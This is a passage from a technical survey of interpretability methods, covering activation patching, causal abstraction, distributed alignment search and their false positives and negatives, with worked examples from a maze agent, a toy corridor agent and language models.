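A follow-up investigation of the same network found that some channels in its last convolutional layer seem to represent directions instead of places. High activation in channel 121 goes with moving up, and in channel 73 with moving right. When the cheese was in its training region and channel 73 was strongly active at a decision square, the agent went right in 98% of mazes, always towards the cheese. With the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went right in 98% of mazes, but the cheese was that way in only 33%. In the other 65%, going right led towards the corner.

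The final layers therefore responded to the signal the same way in both settings, but the signal no longer pointed reliably to the cheese. This suggests that the misgeneralization arises in or before these late channels, not in the step that turns their output into an action.

Setting channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right-hand corner raised the share in which the agent found the cheese from 40% to 52%. Zeroing is a reasonable edit because the channel is often close to zero anyway. But the route to the cheese seldom leads up in these mazes, so weakening any upward signal might have helped. Channel 121 may also only be passing on a mistake from an earlier layer.

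Patching could help trace where the mistake comes from. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the measured output can be an activation inside the network. A tester could patch in the activations of the eleven cheese-tracking channels from a maze with the cheese in a new place, then measure the change in channel 121, which is in a later layer. If channel 121 responds to nearby cheese but not to distant cheese, information about distant cheese is getting lost between the two layers.

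### Belief or motive

The maze results led to a dispute about what the eleven channels are. Mini and colleagues describe them as goal representations and as part of the circuits that motivate the agent to seek cheese. A reader objected that channel 55 might simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about its location, but need not change its desire for cheese.

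One reply was that the channels are not interchangeable. Several encode the cheese's location, but each seems to make the agent more likely to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. A shared record of the location would not obviously need several such channels. Another reply was that any motive must consist of simple operations that are not themselves motives. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the whole pathway that attracts the agent to a place, and channel 55 is part of that pathway.

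The two sides disagree partly because they use "motive" differently. If a motive is the whole pathway, it can include a record of the cheese's location. The more interesting question is whether these channels could change how strongly the agent seeks cheese without changing its representation of where the cheese is.

The evidence favours the location reading. The channels track the cheese even in mazes where the agent passes it by, which would be surprising if they held the agent's current destination. The researchers also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to seek the cheese, and usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. But a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze, and a general desire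 for cheese would not be tied to a location. In an online summary of the work, Mini and colleagues describe the channels as inputs that pass the cheese's location to goal-oriented circuits.

The distinction matters for anyone hoping to control an agent by editing its activations. The reader who raised the objection argued that changing beliefs would not reliably steer a more capable agent, because the same false belief could lead to very different actions depending on the agent's plans. Editing the plan itself is more direct. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes adding vectors for "never step here" or "move down from here" to particular positions in an agent's internal state, to make it solve a level by a longer route. Those edits changed the planned path but not the objects' locations.

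To separate a belief from a motive, the agent needs more than one use for the same belief. Suppose the lamp in the corridor is off and a sign is either green or red. When it is green, the reward is at the end with the coin, and when it is red, the reward is at the other end. The agent has learned both tasks. In the base run, the coin is on the right and the sign is red, so the agent walks left. The tester patches one site from two different sources, both with a green sign:

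| What the site carries | Source has the coin on the left | Source has the coin on the right |
|---|---|---|
| The coin's position | walks right | walks left |
| Whether to approach or avoid the coin | walks right | walks right |
| The chosen end | walks left | walks right |

If the site carries the coin's position, the first patch makes the agent represent the coin as on the left. The sign is still red, so the agent walks right to avoid the coin. The base and source runs both ended on the left, so this result cannot come from copying the source's action. The second patch separates the coin's position from the motive, because the coin is in the same place in both runs and only the motive differs.

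*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design in a language model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The model had to write code for a list of tasks in order. The researchers patched its attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier in the text. A head compares a query, which specifies the information to retrieve, with keys at earlier positions, and copies values from the positions that match.

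In one experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the keys and values for the task list in 250 heads with those from a source run. The model then carried out the source's next task about 94% of the time, even when the source was in a different programming language. In another experiment, they replaced only the queries. The base run had finished task A from the list A, B, D and was about to start B. The source run had finished both A and B, and its next task was C. If the queries carry a record of progress, the patched model should skip B and start D, which neither run would have done next. It did so about 57% of the time, compared with about 3% when the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen heads. They treat the drop from 94% to 57% as a sign that their account is incomplete. The second experiment shows that a patch can change one factor in a decision and leave another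 in place, although the factors it separates are a record of progress and the content of the instructions, rather than a belief and a motive.

The maze network offers no such opportunity because it never learned any other use for the cheese's location. A researcher could freeze its early layers, retrain the later ones to avoid cheese, and then repeat the edit to channel 55. But the retrained layers could learn to steer away from whatever position the channel marked, whether the channel had originally encoded the cheese's location or the network's destination. A more convincing test would use a network trained from the start both to approach and to avoid cheese.

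## Testing a whole causal hypothesis with causal abstraction

Patching a site shows whether the information there affects the agent's choice. Causal abstraction tests an account of the whole calculation, from input to action. The tester writes the suspected algorithm as a small causal model, maps its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether corresponding interventions on the model and the network have matching effects.

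Two causal models are obvious candidates for the corridor agent. Both have one intermediate variable, the target T, and in both the agent walks to T. T is the end with the coin in the coin model and the lit end in the lamp model.

An alignment map specifies which part of the network's state plays the role of T, and which activations there stand for "left" and "right". Let N(x, i) be the state of the network when it runs on input x with an activation intervention i, and let H be the small model. If τ translates the network's states and interventions into those of the model, then H is an abstraction of the network when

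τ(N(x, i)) = H(τ(x), τ(i))

for every input and every intervention that the map covers. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that such agreement does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A "constructive" abstraction adds this by giving every variable its own separate group of units.

Testers mostly use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had with another input. In the small model, they compute T for the source input and use that value when running the base input. In the network, they patch the aligned site with its activation from the source run. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs whose output matches the small model's output under the same intervention.

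Suppose the network follows the lamp, and the tester aligns the coin model's T with the site that carries the lamp's position. The coin model predicts that the patched network will walk to the end where the coin is in the source, but the network walks to the end that is lit in the source. These are the same end in 95% of sources drawn from training, so the coin model gets an IIA of 95% even though it is wrong. On crossed pairs it gets 50%, while the lamp model gets 100% in both cases.

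With a single variable, causal abstraction is little more than patching. The corridor with a sign needs a model with two variables, one for which end the coin is at and one for whether to approach it (green sign) or avoid it (red sign). In a base run with the coin on the right and a red sign, the agent walks left. Changing only the first variable to "left" or only the second to "approach" should make it walk right. Changing both should make it walk left again. A network that turned round whenever anything in its state had changed would pass both single-variable tests but fail the joint one.

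### Distributed alignment search

The simplest alignment assigns each variable to particular neurons, but this can miss a variable that is spread over several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network. The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the hidden neurons' values is more than 1.8.

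For the base (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. For the source (1, 1), they hold 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first neuron from source to base should change the first input to 1 and make the output "true", but the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low. If the tester first undoes the rotation, the two states become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is "true". The network implements the small model, but its individual neurons don't correspond to the model's variables.

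Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent. The tester chooses a site and the number k of rotated coordinates to assign to the variable, starts with a random rotation R, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a base and a source, run the network on both, and save the activations h_b and h_s at the site.
2. Rotate both, giving Rh_b and Rh_s.
3. Swap the first k coordinates of Rh_b for those of Rh_s.
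4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹ and let the later layers finish the calculation.
5. Work out which action the small model predicts for the same interchange, and calculate the loss −log p, where p is the probability that the patched network gives to that action.
6. Adjust R slightly to reduce the loss, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

If the small model predicts "left" and the patched network gives "left" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51. A rotation that raises the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11. If the small model has several variables, each variable gets its own set of coordinates, and the tester can swap in values from several sources at once.

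Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a network that sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both match or neither does. They compared three small models. All three give the right answer for every input, so no behavioural test could separate them. These are the IIA scores for a network with 16 neurons per layer and k = 8:

| Intermediate variables in the small model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
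|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair matches, and whether the right pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Which object comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Chance is 50%. A search through groups of neurons, without rotation, had reached only 60% for the first model in layer 1.

Even when IIA is high, the network can be storing something simpler than the proposed variable. A BERT language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another matched, with 100% IIA, a small model with a variable for whether one word entails another (such as "car" and "vehicle"). But Geiger and colleagues then searched inside the aligned subspace and split it into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. The network had stored the words, not the relation between them. The same check scored 51% in the network that compared pairs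 of objects, so that network seems to have stored the relation itself. In the corridor, a subspace that appears to encode whether the coin and lamp agree might similarly contain the two positions.

### Choosing the pairs

The tester can find informative pairs before testing the network by running both small models on many candidate pairs and keeping those where their predictions differ. The coin and lamp models make different predictions whenever the two objects are at opposite ends in the source. This happens in about 500 in 10,000 pairs drawn from training and in half of all crossed pairs.

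The set should also balance interventions that change the predicted output with ones that do not. If only 10% of the interventions should change the output, a patch that does nothing will score 90%.

Training the alignment maps only on inputs that the network solved correctly can ruin the test. An agent that follows the lamp fails in exactly those episodes in which the coin and lamp are apart, so this filter would remove every source that could separate the two models. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used the filter in *Parasite Features*, and it is reasonable when studying how a network succeeds.

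The test pairs must also be new, because DAS chooses the rotation that gives the small model its highest score on the training pairs. The scores in the table above are for those training pairs. In the corridor, a tester could train on crossed pairs with one set of wall patterns and test on crossed pairs with another. Testing on new pairs that keep the lamp at the coin's end 95% of the time would reveal memorised wall patterns, but not a coin model aligned to the lamp.

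### Modelling the corridor itself

The coin and lamp models describe how the agent chooses an action. To claim that a network encodes how the corridor works, a tester needs a small model whose variables are the coin and the lamp, with an arrow for any effect one has on the other.

The test relies on the fact that intervening on a variable can change its effects but not its causes. Suppose that a network sees the corridor, receives notice of anything that somebody is about to move, and has to predict where both objects will end up. In the base run both are on the right, and in the source run both are on the left. The tester aligns one subspace with the coin and another with the lamp, then patches each separately:

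| What the network has learned | Patching "left" into the coin's subspace | Patching "left" into the lamp's subspace |
|---|---|---|
| The coin controls the lamp | predicts both on the left | predicts only the lamp on the left |
| The lamp controls the coin | predicts only the coin on the left | predicts both on the left |
| A shared draw places both | predicts only the coin on the left | predicts only the lamp on the left |

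The order of the layers can produce a one-way effect that looks like a causal arrow. If the network computes the coin's position in layer 3 and the lamp's in layer 5, then patching layer 5 cannot change anything in layer 3, whatever the network has learned about corridors. Both edits should therefore be made in a layer early enough to affect both predictions.

A more serious problem is that networks often infer causes from effects, so the direction of computation in a network can differ from the direction of causation in the world. Suppose the coin controls the lamp, but the coin is small and the lamp is bright, so the network infers the coin's position from the lamp. Patching the lamp's subspace will then change the predicted position of the coin, as if the network had learned that lamps control coins.

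Telling the two apart requires another variable in the small model, for whether somebody moved the lamp by hand. If the network has learned that the coin controls the lamp, changing this variable from "not moved" to "moved" should stop its estimate of the coin from changing with the lamp. The estimate should keep changing with the lamp if the network has instead learned that the lamp controls the coin.

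### Maps that can fit anything

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction, any network can be mapped to any algorithm that solves the same task. The proof covers the interventions that occur in practice, in which every patched value comes from a run on a real input. It makes five assumptions:

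- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information is lost.
- For every layer and every possible output, some setting of the activations produces that output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

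The first and fourth are easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce nearly all their outputs.

The proof builds a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can give each input a serial number and write that number into every coordinate. Swapping one coordinate from input 17 into input 4 then produces a combination, "17 and 4", that no natural run contains. The map can translate this combination back into any unused activations, including ones that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough of these, because there are only countably many combinations but uncountably many activations for each answer. The proof requires only that the network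 has distinct activations for each input and can produce each output.

The experiments show gradient descent can find such maps. The language task was to complete a sentence that introduces, say, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The small model has one variable for whether the giver is the first or second person named, and outputs the other person's name. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. IIA reached 100% for randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models could not do the task.

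The theorem is less of a problem for choosing between the coin and lamp models than this suggests, because its last assumption requires the network and the algorithm to agree when nobody intervenes. On crossed inputs, an agent that follows the lamp disagrees with the coin model half the time, so the coin model is not an abstraction of it under any map. IIA alone may not reveal this, because it scores only patched runs, and a powerful map can supply an ability that the network lacks. The tester should therefore first compare the network's unpatched outputs with the coin model's. Patching a run into itself gives the same outputs, since any invertible map then returns the original activations.

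Maps this powerful also make it hard to tell apart different algorithms that produce the same outputs. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to use one of two procedures for the same logical task, then tested both procedures on each network. With linear maps, the procedure a network was trained to use scored perfectly in the second layer, where training had placed its variables. The other procedure scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. With nonlinear maps, the gap almost disappeared.

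One result supports using different people's names in the training and test sentences, so that a map can't succeed by memorising names. With this split, even the complex maps failed on a randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. On the trained version they still reached 100%, and linear maps did reasonably well.

### What linear maps assume

The proof does not work for linear maps, because a linear map applies the same weights to every input. A rotation of a site with d units has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are, so it cannot map each combination of base and source to its own destination. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task.

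Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network stores its variables along directions in activation space. If it doesn't, the test may miss a variable that the network uses. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude, so no rotation can separate the two. It also reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. This is some support for the assumption, although most searches have looked only for linear representations.

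Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables, unrestricted maps find them everywhere, and there is no principled way to decide how complex a map to allow between those extremes. Choosing between linear and nonlinear probes involves the same trade-off.

*Parasite Features* shows that even linear maps are not safe. Suppose a site holds one number for the coin, c, and one for the lamp, s, each +1 for right and −1 for left. The later layers use only s. Consider the map

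(c, s) → (c, s − c).

To patch the coin, the tester replaces the first coordinate with the source's and then inverts the map. The lamp's number becomes

s_new = s_base − c_base + c_source.

If the coin and lamp were together in the base, s_new equals c_source, and the agent walks to wherever the coin was in the source. The coin now appears to control an agent that ignores it. These are the coin model's IIA scores for this network when sources are crossed:

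| Alignment of T | Crossed bases | Bases with coin and lamp together |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp's own direction | 50% | 50% |
| A direction 30° from the coin's, towards the lamp's | 62.5% | 75% |
| The linear map above | 75% | 100% |

The test therefore has to cross the bases as well as the sources, even though the small model's prediction depends only on the source. A lamp probe would also detect this. If the two runs differ only in the coin, the lamp is on the right in both, but the probe would decode it as on the left from the patched activations.

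When the map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output, Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can do this whenever both directions exist and the activations are well enough separated along them, and they prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

In one experiment, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether Pythia-1b continued with a singular or plural verb, although gender doesn't affect verbs in English. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. The second experiment is more troubling because it tested a plausible hypothesis, taken from an established benchmark, that language models add two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama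 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Patching the variable from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64, for example, should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81.

The researchers then deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found. Accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which suggests that the model hardly needed the subspace, although the researchers acknowledge that other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss. The geometry also supported this conclusion, because the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For a real dependence, in which the subject's number determines the verb's, the two directions could be aligned.

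### Limits on the map

Several proposals from 2026 restrict the map in other ways. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes the map in advance. The small model's variables are activations kept from the original network, so the map needs no training, which could otherwise exploit its flexibility. However, this method can miss variables spread over several neurons, as in the network with the 20° rotation.

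*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations using linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector. A similar limit in the corridor would exclude the map (c, s) → (c, s − c), which stretches some vectors by a factor of 1.62. It would still allow rotations, including the one that scores 62.5%.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) gives each variable a separate group of units, penalises maps that leave out real causal influences, and intervenes on several variables at once. It concludes that together these measures make contrived maps less likely but do not eliminate them.

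### Several explanations for one network

Even without complicated maps, more than one small model can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate alignment. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "either, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both reached an IIA of 100%. Each algorithm also fitted several different groups of neurons.

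This matters less for questions about where the agent walks than for questions about how the network represents the corridor's causal structure. Any small model that matches the network on all crossed inputs, with and without interventions, must predict the right walks, so if the agent follows the coin, every surviving model will have it follow the coin. But one model might compute the coin's position directly, while another might compute the lamp's position and then whether the coin is at the same end. If both fit, the test hasn't shown whether the network works out the lamp's position as a step towards finding the coin.

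Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. One is to stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. The other is to add stricter criteria until only one explanation remains.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends a version of the first. It accepts the theorem about unrestricted maps and the claim that a network implements an algorithm relative to whichever class of maps one allows. Even a contrived map gives the tester control over the network's output, but it may lack explanatory value, which depends on whether the alignment predicts what happens with inputs that weren't used to find it. If a child has learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces by judging whether each pair matches, the same procedure should work for a pair of arrows. An alignment that doesn't reflect how the system works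 is unlikely to extend to new inputs in this way, and the failure of the complex maps on new names supports this argument.

In the corridor, however, it matters which inputs are new. A coin model aligned to the lamp would extend to new walls, new lighting and longer corridors, and would fail only when somebody moved the coin or the lamp without the other.

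## False positives, false negatives and the checks against them

Tests with crossed inputs can still give false positives and false negatives. A false positive can occur when an edit to the activations turns the agent around through a pathway that the network never uses in an ordinary run. A false negative can occur when an edit leaves the agent's walk unchanged even though the agent relies on the edited site.

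### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the first mistake with a network of three neurons. In the corridor, let x be +1 if the coin is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let the agent walk right when the network's output is positive. The neurons hold (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The first neuron responds to the coin but has no effect on the output. The second could steer the agent but is always 0, so the third alone determines what the agent does.

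A tester copies activations from a run with the coin on the left into a run with the coin on the right. The tester patches each neuron separately and also patches the direction halfway between the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first neuron differs, but the patch changes both neurons by the same amount, which sets the second to −1.

| What the tester patches | Neurons afterwards | Output |
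|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first neuron | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction between the first and second | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last patch turns the agent round just as patching the third neuron does, although it works through a neuron that no input activates. The same kind of patch can make an agent that follows the lamp appear to follow the coin. If the neurons hold (c, 0, s), where c is the coin and s is the lamp, the output is s. Patching the mixed direction from a source in which only the coin has moved still gives −1. This is the mechanism behind parasite features, and on crossed bases and sources the coin model would again get an IIA of 75%.

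To detect such cases, Makelov and colleagues split the direction into two parts, one of which has no effect on the next layer because that layer's weights cancel it out. They remove this part and patch with the other. If the patch's effect collapses, it was coming from the cancelled part.

They tried this on GPT-2 Small, a language model that can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which of the two names comes up twice, and later heads copy the other one. Between them lies a block of neurons, the layer 8 MLP, that earlier work had found to play no significant part. DAS nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to carry the position of the names. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained a second direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The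 figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, and above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong one:

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on the ignored part, and replacing all the activations slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Makelov and colleagues expect every MLP between two communicating components to contain such a misleading direction. They therefore advise testers to patch bottlenecks such as the residual stream and to look for other evidence of how a direction works.

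Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects good directions. In the three-neuron network, the output ignores any change that leaves 2h₂ + h₃ the same, and much of the third neuron's own direction falls into that category. Without it, the patch keeps only 20% of its effect and moves the output from 1 to 0.6. The mixed direction does better, keeping 40%, so here the check ranks the two directions the wrong way round. (Rescaling what remains to unit length doesn't help, since both become the same direction and keep their full effect.)

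Wu and colleagues also regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure, since three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. But Wu and colleagues point out that, on that measure, lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 also counts as a reduction of about 50%.

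The criticism is stronger for a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which concerned facts such as the city in which a landmark stands. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it only had to produce the source's answer for that pair and may fail for any other. A corridor test with one base and one source would have the same weakness.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues think these directions reflect how a network really spreads information over its neurons. Makelov and colleagues concede that the mixed direction looks like the working one after a suitable rotation of the three neurons. Their best evidence comes from a different experiment, in which they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Random weights have not been trained to carry the position of a name,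 so finding an effective direction in the MLP is poor evidence that the trained weights carry it.

### States the network never produces

The mixed patch leaves the second neuron at −1, a value that never occurs naturally. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that edits often produce unnatural states. Suppose the states for "coin on the right" fill a disc of radius 1, with one state at the disc's right-hand edge and another at its top. Combining the first coordinate of the right-hand state with the second coordinate of the top state gives a point 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. With enough pairs, this happens for nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured unnatural states in practice from patches along the average difference between two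 classes, a variant of DAS, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a large dictionary of features.

An unnatural state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. They may, for example, respond only to whether a number is positive. It is harmful if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues construct a small classifier in which one unit computes

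max(0, a + b − c − d).

This unit outputs 0 for every natural state of classes A and B. To turn a B into an A, the tester adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A only because the unit now outputs 0.5. If the tester moves the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the unit outputs 0 again and the answer is no longer A. In an extended version of the classifier, the same edit gives answer A in some contexts and an unrelated answer, C, in others, so a tester who tried only the first kind of context would miss the problem.

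Whether an unnatural state undermines a test also depends on what the tester claims. In the three-neuron network, the mixed patch produces exactly the output that a coin on the left would, so it supports the claim that this layer as a whole can change the walk, but not the claim that the mixed direction normally carries the coin's position.

The usual check measures how far edited states lie from natural ones. Grant and colleagues use the straight-line distance and the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. They compare the result with the distance between two samples of natural states. Distance alone can mislead. In the three-neuron network, the good patch, which changes the third neuron, gives a state 2 units from the nearest natural one, while the mixed patch gives a state 1.41 units away. The tester also has to check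 which units have unusual values and whether later computation uses them. After the good patch, every neuron has a value that occurs naturally, and the mismatch involves the first neuron, which doesn't affect the output.

Crossed inputs provide a better comparison. If the tester patches in a coin on the left while the lamp stays on the right, a real episode with that arrangement shows what the activations should look like. But if the coin and lamp were always on the same side in training, even the real episode may put the network into an unfamiliar state.

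Testers can also discourage unnatural states while training the alignment. Grant and colleagues penalised the distance between each edited state and the average natural state with the intended values. On artificial data, training with this penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was above 99% in both cases, and the alignments transferred better to new classes. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, adding a moderate amount of the penalty to the ordinary DAS loss also reduced the distance without lowering IIA. They warn that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

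### Inflated effects

Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single DAS direction for the sentiment of movie reviews scored 109.8% in the language model Pythia-1.4b. Their code patched the direction at every position of a layer. Copying the whole state at every position always scores exactly 100%, so patching one part of the state apparently had a larger effect than patching all of it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations at a site, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each activation. For small changes, patching a direction d of length 1 changes the output by

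(w · d)(d · Δ).

If the tester divides the state into perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the combined effect of the other directions opposes it.

Suppose that moving the coin to the left changes a site's two activations by Δ = (1, 0), and that the network's preference for walking left is their sum, so w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state raises the preference by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway between Δ and w raises it by 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction lowers it by 0.207. The extra 0.207 arises because the halfway patch moves the second activation by 0.354, even though moving the real coin does not change that activation. If the preference depended only on the second activation, so that w = (0, 1),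 patching the whole state would have no effect, but patching along the new halfway direction would still raise the preference by 0.5, which is another example of a dormant pathway.

The usual training objective for DAS favours such directions. Its cross-entropy loss, −log p, keeps falling as the intended action becomes more probable, even beyond its probability in the source run. If the agent in the source run walks left with probability 0.99, a patch that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.01. A patch that doubles the logit difference has a loss of 0.0001, so training pushes towards the exaggerated patch. A squared-error loss on the gap from the source run's logit difference would penalise the exaggeration.

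Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the two objectives in 14 language models, at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. With cross-entropy, patching the DAS direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. The median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. With squared error, the median difference from the whole-state effect was 3%. Earlier in the network, in six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 places.

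The 109.8% result is weaker evidence than these comparisons. When Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment, they got 114.7%, with an interval of 85% to 137%, which includes 100%. The original code also trained the direction only at the adjective, so the training objective did not act on the site where the direction scored above 100%.

As a check, they recommend patching the whole state at the same site and comparing the effects. Because a site may matter only in combination with another, they also measure what it adds when the tester patches a second region of the same layer, and use the larger figure. If the learned direction exceeds it, the excess is not further evidence about the site. If the whole state has no clear positive effect, the learned effect does not show that the network uses the site. These results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B reading a review that calls a movie "sweet" and says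 that the reviewer "cherished" it, as a share of the effect of replacing the entire input:

| Place in the review | Learned direction | Whole state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | no excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | mostly excess |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | no evidence that the network uses this place |

The tester can also hold the attention weights at their values from the base run. At "cherished", this removed 89% of the learned effect. The patch had worked mainly by making the last word attend more to the verb. Copying the verb's whole state does not increase that attention as much.

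This check measures the size of a direction's effect, not what the direction represents. The MLP direction in GPT-2 fails because patching it has an effect of 46.7%, against −8% for patching all the activations. The mixed direction in the three-neuron network passes because its effect exactly equals that of the whole state. The residual-stream direction also has a larger effect than the full patch, 140.7% against 123.6%, although Makelov and colleagues have good independent evidence for that direction. An excess may not show up in IIA, which counts only whether the answer is right, because both patches can score 100% even when one has a larger effect.

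In the corridor, the source run for this comparison should differ from the base run only in the coin's position. If the lamp has moved as well, the whole state carries both changes, so a direction that moves only the coin may legitimately have a different effect.

### Redundancy and compensation

False negatives often arise because the network stores more than one copy of the information. If the agent walks left only when two channels both indicate "left", a sweep over single channels will miss them. To find the second channel, the tester patches the first, leaves it patched, and repeats the sweep. Patching the second then moves the logit difference from −4.6 to 4.6.

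Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the same idea with ablation. For every component u, they compare the effect of removing it from the intact network with the effect of removing it after a known set S has gone:

growth = size of effect(u, with S removed) − size of effect(u, with S present).

Gong and colleagues tested this on the heads that copy names in GPT-2 Small. The model's logit difference between the right and wrong names is 2.57, and removing the three main heads lowers it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times the damage expected from their individual effects. The growth score separated the backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact model. They also prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component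 until the tester removes something else.

Compensation is common in language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which might otherwise explain it. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many individual heads in later layers, although the repair was imperfect and varied between inputs.

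The term "self-repair" suggests that a component responds to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a simpler explanation, that the component was already opposing the signal. They vary the strength λ of a signal from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information) to −1 (the value from the opposite input), and describe a later component's contribution by a straight line:

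contribution = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose the main channel adds 6λ to the agent's preference for the coin's end and a counterweight adds −2λ, so the normal preference is 4. Removing the coin signal sets both terms to zero. The preference falls by 4, although the main channel directly contributed 6, so the difference of 2 looks like repair.

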